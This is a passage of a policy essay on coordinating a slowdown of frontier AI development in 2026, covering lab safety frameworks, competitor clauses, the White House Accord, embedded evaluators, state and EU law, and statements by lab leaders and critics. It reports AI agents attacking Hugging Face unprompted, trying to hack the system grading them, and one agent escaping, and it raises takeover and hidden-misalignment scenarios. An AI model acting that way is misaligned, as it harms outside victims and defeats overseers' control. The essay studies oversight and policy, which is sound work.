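That promise is important if alignment stays hard, but its value depends on what would change the company's mind. People could disagree about whether slow progress in alignment research means that the problem has no solution or that it needs six more months. The company would also have to decide while its best models were bringing in money and its rivals kept developing theirs. The promise would be much stronger if the company set a clear standard in advance instead of relying on a judgment made under that pressure.

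An early, smaller-scale test will come in January. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. An extension, particularly while rivals are releasing stronger models, would show more willingness to make sacrifices for safety than the original six weeks did. If Anthropic does not extend the delay, outsiders will need to know what standard it applied to tell whether its safety work was good enough or it had simply waited as long as it was willing to.

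## Written commitments, outside checks and law

Long before the pauses of 2026, the leading developers had published rules for when they would hold back. Such a rule matters most when a rival is about to move ahead, because a binding rule would still require the company to wait. Most of the published rules allow the company to proceed in that case.

### When the safety frameworks call for a halt

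Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each base their safety framework on levels of dangerous capability in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
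|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | Nothing automatic; it promises a delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | High capability holds up release until safeguards are ready; Critical capability also holds up development | A listed capability holds up release until the company accepts a case that the model is safe enough |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | Internal review bodies |
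| Internal deployment | Risk reports cover internal models that add significant risk | Covers internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones | Covers large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| If a rival lacks equal safeguards | The strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, not promises | May lower its own requirements, on conditions | May make its adoption of the measures depend on what others do |

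In all three cases, the company tests its own model, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. When Astra reached the Critical level, for example, OpenAI itself decided that its new safeguards were sufficient.

A threshold also constrains a company only to the extent that someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that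 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If a costly safeguard depended on the difference, a company could choose whichever answer suited it without lying.

### What a rival's carelessness permits

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. If another developer releases or builds a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

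The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can already get help with hacking from an unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same request. The reasoning works much less well for misalignment, because a second badly controlled system adds its own danger. If two systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one system. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to conclude that this increase was not meaningful.

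Staying safer than the rival is also an easy condition to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. The process could repeat, since a company that lowers its requirements gives the next one a reason to do the same. A conditional promise is reasonable in an assurance game, where each developer wants to match the others. But OpenAI's condition refers to the least careful developer with a comparable model, so one careless rival could trigger it even if nine others were careful.

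Anthropic's original promise was much firmer. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safeguards. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being close to causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before using that exception.

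Version 2, from October 2024, kept the commitment to pause but added a footnote saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it relies more on published plans and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Time reported that the company now promised a delay only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

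The industry's best-known promise of unilateral restraint lasted 29 months before Anthropic withdrew it because of competition. This is strong evidence that a written commitment may not survive a race. The new condition is also easy to escape, because the top position in public rankings changed several times in the autumn of 2026. Yet nine months after weakening its text, Anthropic postponed a training run even though no rival had agreed to do the same. Its conduct had become stricter than its written policy, so outsiders trying to predict its next decision have to rely mainly on the judgment of its leaders.

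### The White House Accord

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies accepted voluntary commitments negotiated with the Biden administration, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues compared these commitments with practice by writing a detailed scoring guide for each one and applying it to what every company had publicly disclosed.

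OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they didn't describe, since the scores counted only disclosed work. But outsiders couldn't tell whether they had kept a promise that matters a great deal for containing dangerous models.

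President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
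- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

Unlike many earlier promises about releases, the Accord covers training. But the auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could therefore pass with controls that work as planned but are far too weak for its next model. The four layers also include no capability limit, no rule about when to stop and no penalty.

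The board committee could still be useful, because a safety team that reports to independent directors can take its warnings to them when executives won't listen. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

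Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Earlier that month he had refused to slow American AI, and on the day of the signing he vowed not to "stifle" it. According to the Accord, laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could help them build trust, but each can still leave without breaking any law.

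### Evaluators inside the company

Outside checks used to focus on finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place a model runs, and nobody can learn this by questioning the model. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea, but the attack supports its argument.

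Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. On September 18 the company announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the partnership over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

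A team from METR was the first to receive employee-like access, in an arrangement announced on October 15. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They may publish what they find, and Anthropic cannot veto it. The company can remove sensitive information in categories agreed in advance, but it decides for itself what they cover.

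This was an improvement on the earlier terms. For their 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, though it removed nothing. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked on site at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment. They did not investigate the earlier episodes during training, so they could not explain why OpenAI had missed the first warnings.

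The first large assessment under the new access showed how much the power to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could have helped other developers move faster. That is a good reason, since speeding up rivals would make the race worse. But it means readers have to trust METR's judgment, because they cannot repeat its reasoning. METR was at least free to say when an important conclusion depended on something it could not show.

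*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the access began that METR was too small and too close to the company. METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it worked from a research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. The October terms partly answer this objection, because Anthropic gave up its veto over findings. But Anthropic can still send METR's evaluators away, while a bank has no right to do that to the examiners Anthropic compares them to. By December 15, Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

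Evaluators also need clear claims to test, and more authority would not help them without those. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science doesn't yet support. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that companies don't make standardized statements about risk that could be clearly confirmed or refuted, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to seize control. An evaluator with full access can count how many computers a company uses for research, or check whether it kept to a 14-day wait, but cannot yet certify that a very capable model is aligned. Embedded evaluators can therefore do much more to make pacing credible than to show that controlled deployment is safe.

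### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives published safety frameworks some legal force. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

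SB 53 also covers internal deployment. A developer's framework has to explain how the developer will manage catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, but the state can learn from them about a dangerous internal model that the company never intends to sell.

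However, each company writes the framework that the law requires it to follow. If the framework allows weaker safeguards when a rival has none, the company can weaken its safeguards and still be following the framework. It can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and explains the change. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the strictest rules cover. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as transparency laws. He had thought this approach right while the risks were unclear, but no longer considered it enough.

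The European Union's AI Act is stricter about models on its market. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026 by restricting a model, having it withdrawn from the European market, or fining the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

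The EU AI Act is weakest on internal deployment, because it mainly covers models that a company places on the European market and largely exempts research before that. The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so the Act might not have covered it. A voluntary code of practice calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Neither California nor the EU requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model.

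### From a leaked bill to five principles

Amodei's proposals became much stricter during 2026. In June he proposed that the United States regulate AI models somewhat like airplanes, which need government approval before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

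The bill Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker in important ways. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In June, Amodei had said the government should authorize and inspect private evaluators, but the draft would not have required them to have a license. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a danger developed slowly, as misalignment might, the evidence might not meet that standard until it was too late. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

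Six weeks later, Amodei published five principles for legislation, as described by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies, or organizations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block releases as well as internal training and deployment.
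- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to give them roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit:** the law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors.
- **Pacing:** the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Licensed evaluators and a defined administrative process for blocking models each address a separate criticism of the draft. The power over internal training and deployment is new since June, and it matters most for misalignment because OpenAI's worst incidents happened before any release. Amodei also wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that following it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic of Anthropic's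 strategy, strongly agreed with both points.

A principle is easier to write than a law, though. The last two principles don't define how much more capable a model must be before the waiting period applies, or how fast is too fast. A company would try to shape these details in its favor.

The political prospects are uncertain. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. The administration's own national policy framework was still only a proposal as of July (White House, 2026).

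### Whether law can change the race

Amodei's main argument for legislation is that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. That company may be the one that sees the least danger. A law can work without convincing that company of the danger, as long as it makes rushing a bad choice.

In the two-developer example, an expected penalty for haste works like a reward for care. When haste carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected penalty would have to exceed 10.8 percent of the value of winning safely to produce an assurance game. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine itself would have to be twice as large, or more than $216 billion when winning safely is worth $1 trillion.

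No existing law imposes a fine close to that size, and a company might go bankrupt before paying it. The power to block training or release seems much more promising because it removes the advantage a developer hoped to gain by rushing, and it works before a disaster rather than after one. But regulators would need to know which models to block, and would face the same lack of evidence that led Westover to prefer limits on computing power.

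American law cannot directly bind a Chinese developer, so Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centers, better protection of secrets and a crackdown on distillation. This could preserve the American lead, which would leave some room for a slowdown. But the controls could also make an agreement harder to reach if China sees them as an attempt to win.

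During the Chinese president's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline through which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline could keep either government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not show either side how fast the other is training new models, which each would need to know before agreeing to slow down.

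In public statements, China's government has moved toward stricter AI rules. Its planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems throughout their life, according to the news site ifeng. That month, the Communist Party journal Qiushi published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Official essays are weak evidence of what Chinese companies will do, but they count against the assumption that China would race regardless of what the United States did. Trump's refusal to slow down gives Beijing reason to doubt that the United States would show restraint.

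Antitrust law is an obstacle to voluntary agreements. In the United States, competitors may not agree to restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like an agreement to limit supply. The companies might defend it as a safety measure, but their lawyers would probably advise against relying on that defense. Developing shared testing standards, as the Accord proposes, is less risky than agreeing on release dates. This is an argument for legislation, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with one another. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.

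The danger of capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, is harder to remove. Leading companies understand the technology best and can most easily afford to comply, so they may favor rules that keep smaller competitors out. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of this. The leaked bill partly supports the accusation, since it would not have required evaluators to have a license and would have made models hard to block. The five principles are evidence against it, because they would let the government halt Anthropic's own training. The accusation will become less convincing if Anthropic lobbies as hard for that power as it does for export controls on China.

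## What lab leaders, staff and critics say

By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their rivals had publicly supported slower AI development, and more than a thousand employees had asked for a way to make that happen. If they mean what they say, the first of the four conditions, belief in the danger, holds at several leading companies. Their statements are weaker evidence about the second condition, because people can sincerely fear a technology and still build it at full speed.

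### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. They warned that AI research might soon be automated and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

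Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the letter was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 on August 2 and named Sutskever as a signer. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, used LinkedIn employee counts to estimate what share of each company had signed by the first evening.

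| Company | Share who had signed | Employees | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

About 4 percent of employees at the three companies combined signed the letter. The figure for Google is probably too high, since the signatures include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the employee count seems to cover only DeepMind. The 96 percent who didn't sign may have disagreed, or may not have seen the letter on its first day.

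Senior people were much more likely to sign. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, also signed and wrote that models were doing more of his team's work every month. These people know the technology well and have some power over how fast it develops.

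Most signers at Anthropic and OpenAI probably risked little, because both companies endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, so some of them may have expected trouble. Signing was probably hardest at Meta, where chief executive Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for pacing and was surprised that discussion of AI was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor.

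Comments from 70 signers show that people with very different beliefs signed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's whole project "insane and suicidal". Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google gave a reason that bears directly on staged deployment: developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

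Soares thought the letter was much too mild. He said experts were divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilization at 2 to 20 percent and those who put it above 90 percent, and that a bridge would be closed at once if its engineers were that divided. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people with different views could sign it. That was probably good politics, but it makes the letter weaker evidence of how worried the signers are.

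Surveys can reach people who would never sign a letter, but their results also depend on wording. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 survey in which 93 percent of experts agreed that "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the survey predates the events of 2026. Each expert could also decide what "sufficiently dangerous" meant, so some might consider OpenAI's brief slowdown before it released Astra exactly what they had asked for, and others a clear violation.

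### How Amodei's position changed

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable. If one company held back, he argued, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

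Amodei was already worried about the danger, and that same month he had agreed with Hassabis that a pause by everyone would be better for the world if it could be enforced. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. Amodei signed the letter in July, and on September 12 he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

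The first of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that the pace of progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He thought people shouldn't dismiss the attack for doing little damage, because he feared that a more capable swarm might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also didn't see the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened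 to it.

He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he saw no good use for the extra time while models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he thought companies would use the time to study and align their current models and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that the work was adequate. The public would also have longer to decide how it wanted AI to be used.

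Amodei's plan had three steps: embedding evaluators at every frontier company, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, which would help others verify a slowdown but would not itself slow development. Eleven weeks later, it delayed its own training.

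This is some of the best evidence for Sutskever's prediction that people will become more cautious once they see what AI can do. Amodei had feared AI for years, but a visible failure helped persuade him to support a slowdown he had thought unworkable eight months earlier. He still held to his old objection, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. If alignment needs more time than that, his September position has the same problem as his January one.

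### Other leaders

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that leaders of the four biggest American AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the publication of Amodei's essay. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

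Altman later explained that AI progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. He thought they were well worth it, and said that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness (quoted in ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Pachocki had gone further a week before Amodei's essay, saying he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

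Zuckerberg objected that every developer already has a strong incentive to align its models, because people won't want to use AI agents that don't do what they ask. He also cited companies' legal liability for harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer and had not asked anyone else to do the same.

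Customers punish some kinds of misalignment, such as an agent that buys the wrong plane ticket. But many ChatGPT users liked being flattered by GPT-4o, and the victims of the Hugging Face attack were not customers of the model that attacked them. A misaligned model waiting for a better opportunity would also do what its users asked in the meantime. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for faults that customers notice, which ordinary product testing is also most likely to catch.

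He made a better point about computing power, saying that Meta would commit a significant majority of its computers to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. This resembles the limit that Larsen and Dean proposed, although Meta gave no precise figure and named nobody to check it. If Meta kept to it, it might do more to slow dangerous research than a rival that endorsed pacing but kept its research running.

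Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also thought companies could solve safety problems themselves. He said they should pause if they find that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He denied that companies must choose between speed and safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Nvidia sells chips to companies in the race, so Huang has an interest in its continuing. At the same event, Amodei responded to the worry that a slowdown would mean lost benefits. He said companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value AI could already provide, so they could gain more from it even if it stopped improving.

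### The critics' case

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and put its potential market at $30 trillion.

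In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". In Karpf's view, Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the stock market listing. Karpf also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to their supervisors only when those supervisors can call on serious government penalties. He thought the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He wanted strict liability instead, arguing that if companies had to pay whenever their models hacked someone, they would slow down to avoid being "fined out of existence".

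Anthropic went public on schedule, as Karpf expected. Eleven days later, it announced that it would postpone its next training run, so the listing did not rule out a small sacrifice. By then Amodei was proposing that the government be able to block training at his own company, which is much closer to the outside force that Karpf wanted. But a six-week delay that hardly slows research doesn't test Karpf's main claim that a company will not restrain itself when doing so really hurts. Karpf could also fairly object that Amodei proposed nothing like the penalties he had in mind.

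Goertzel (2026) doubted that Amodei's AI slowdown was ever meant to succeed, as his title, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, suggests. He thought much of what Amodei and others said was reasonable, but that their sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism. Goertzel has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, and he strongly disagrees with Yudkowsky that building it would kill everyone.

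Goertzel didn't think this required a deliberate lie. He thought people want both to get ahead and to do right by their group, and avoid the pain of that conflict by telling themselves they are managing it better than they are. A leader could honestly believe he wanted to slow down while choosing terms, such as cooperation from China, that would let him continue. If Goertzel was right, sincere belief is a poor guide to conduct, which matters a great deal for the hope behind staged deployment. But his theory is hard to test, because he could explain a broken promise as self-interest and a kept one as part of the same mixture of motives.

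Other critics saw ordinary business strategy. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions in a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, accused Amodei of seeking safety rules that would protect established companies from competitors. Berkowitz noted that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. At the time, congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. The companies also had reason to want clear rules because the Trump administration had held up several of their models that summer with little explanation.

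David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was only a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". OpenAI paused some of its training less than two weeks later, though only after one of its agents had escaped. Anthropic postponed its training run four weeks after the election, too late to affect the vote. Both companies therefore met Sacks's challenge, if any voluntary slowdown counts.

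Critics also argue that no company will wait for long while others continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". According to Goertzel, Beijing denounced Amodei's essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook". Musk is also hard to rely on. His company was the only notable one missing from the July letter, his September endorsement included no commitment, and after raising an alarm about AI in 2014 he set out to build AGI himself.

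Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google who signed the letter, thought that making everyone's fears public could lead to agreement. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies all see that the others want to slow down too. Such knowledge would help in an assurance game, but each side would also need to see what the others were doing, which a signature or social media post doesn't show.

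### Statements that cost something

Endorsing a slowdown costs a company very little. Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic, and that 90 percent of sincere leaders would endorse pacing, but so would 60 percent of strategic ones. After hearing an endorsement, the observer should raise the chance that the leader is sincere only from 50 to 60 percent:

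0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Suppose that sincere and strategic leaders are equally common, and that 30 percent of the sincere ones would accept a large loss for safety but only 5 percent of the strategic ones would. A leader who accepts the loss is then about 86 percent likely to be sincere. The numbers are invented, but they show why one real sacrifice can be better evidence of sincerity than a dozen endorsements.

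Statements by staff have another weakness, because employees chose to work at these companies. People who consider the work reckless may never apply, or may leave, which makes the staff seem less worried than AI researchers in general. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI and think careful developers should be among those building it, which has the opposite effect. The letter is therefore not a reliable guide to what the whole field thinks.

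Jacob Coxon probably gave up the most to make his statement. He had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, and on September 8, about ten weeks before the company went public, he announced that he was leaving. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which he had worked for, of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hubinger supported him publicly while still leading alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen that message when it was about to sell shares.

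Altman decided not to take OpenAI public in 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. A listing could have raised a great deal of money, so the delay may also be evidence that OpenAI will give up money for safety. But Karpf had described Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, and if OpenAI was behind, it might have had good commercial reasons to wait.

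Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, noted that Altman and Amodei were publicly worrying about runaway AI in the 2010s, before either had a large AI business to protect. They therefore probably didn't invent their fears to keep out competitors. Their history also shows that people can hold such fears for years while building the technology faster and faster.

Lobbying is harder to dismiss as talk, because companies pay for it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complained that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to work against what they say in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI had said it supported mandatory national safety requirements and state laws that strengthen AI safety. A company might sincerely prefer one national rule to many state ones,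 but if it opposes state audits before a national rule exists, the result for now is no mandatory audit.
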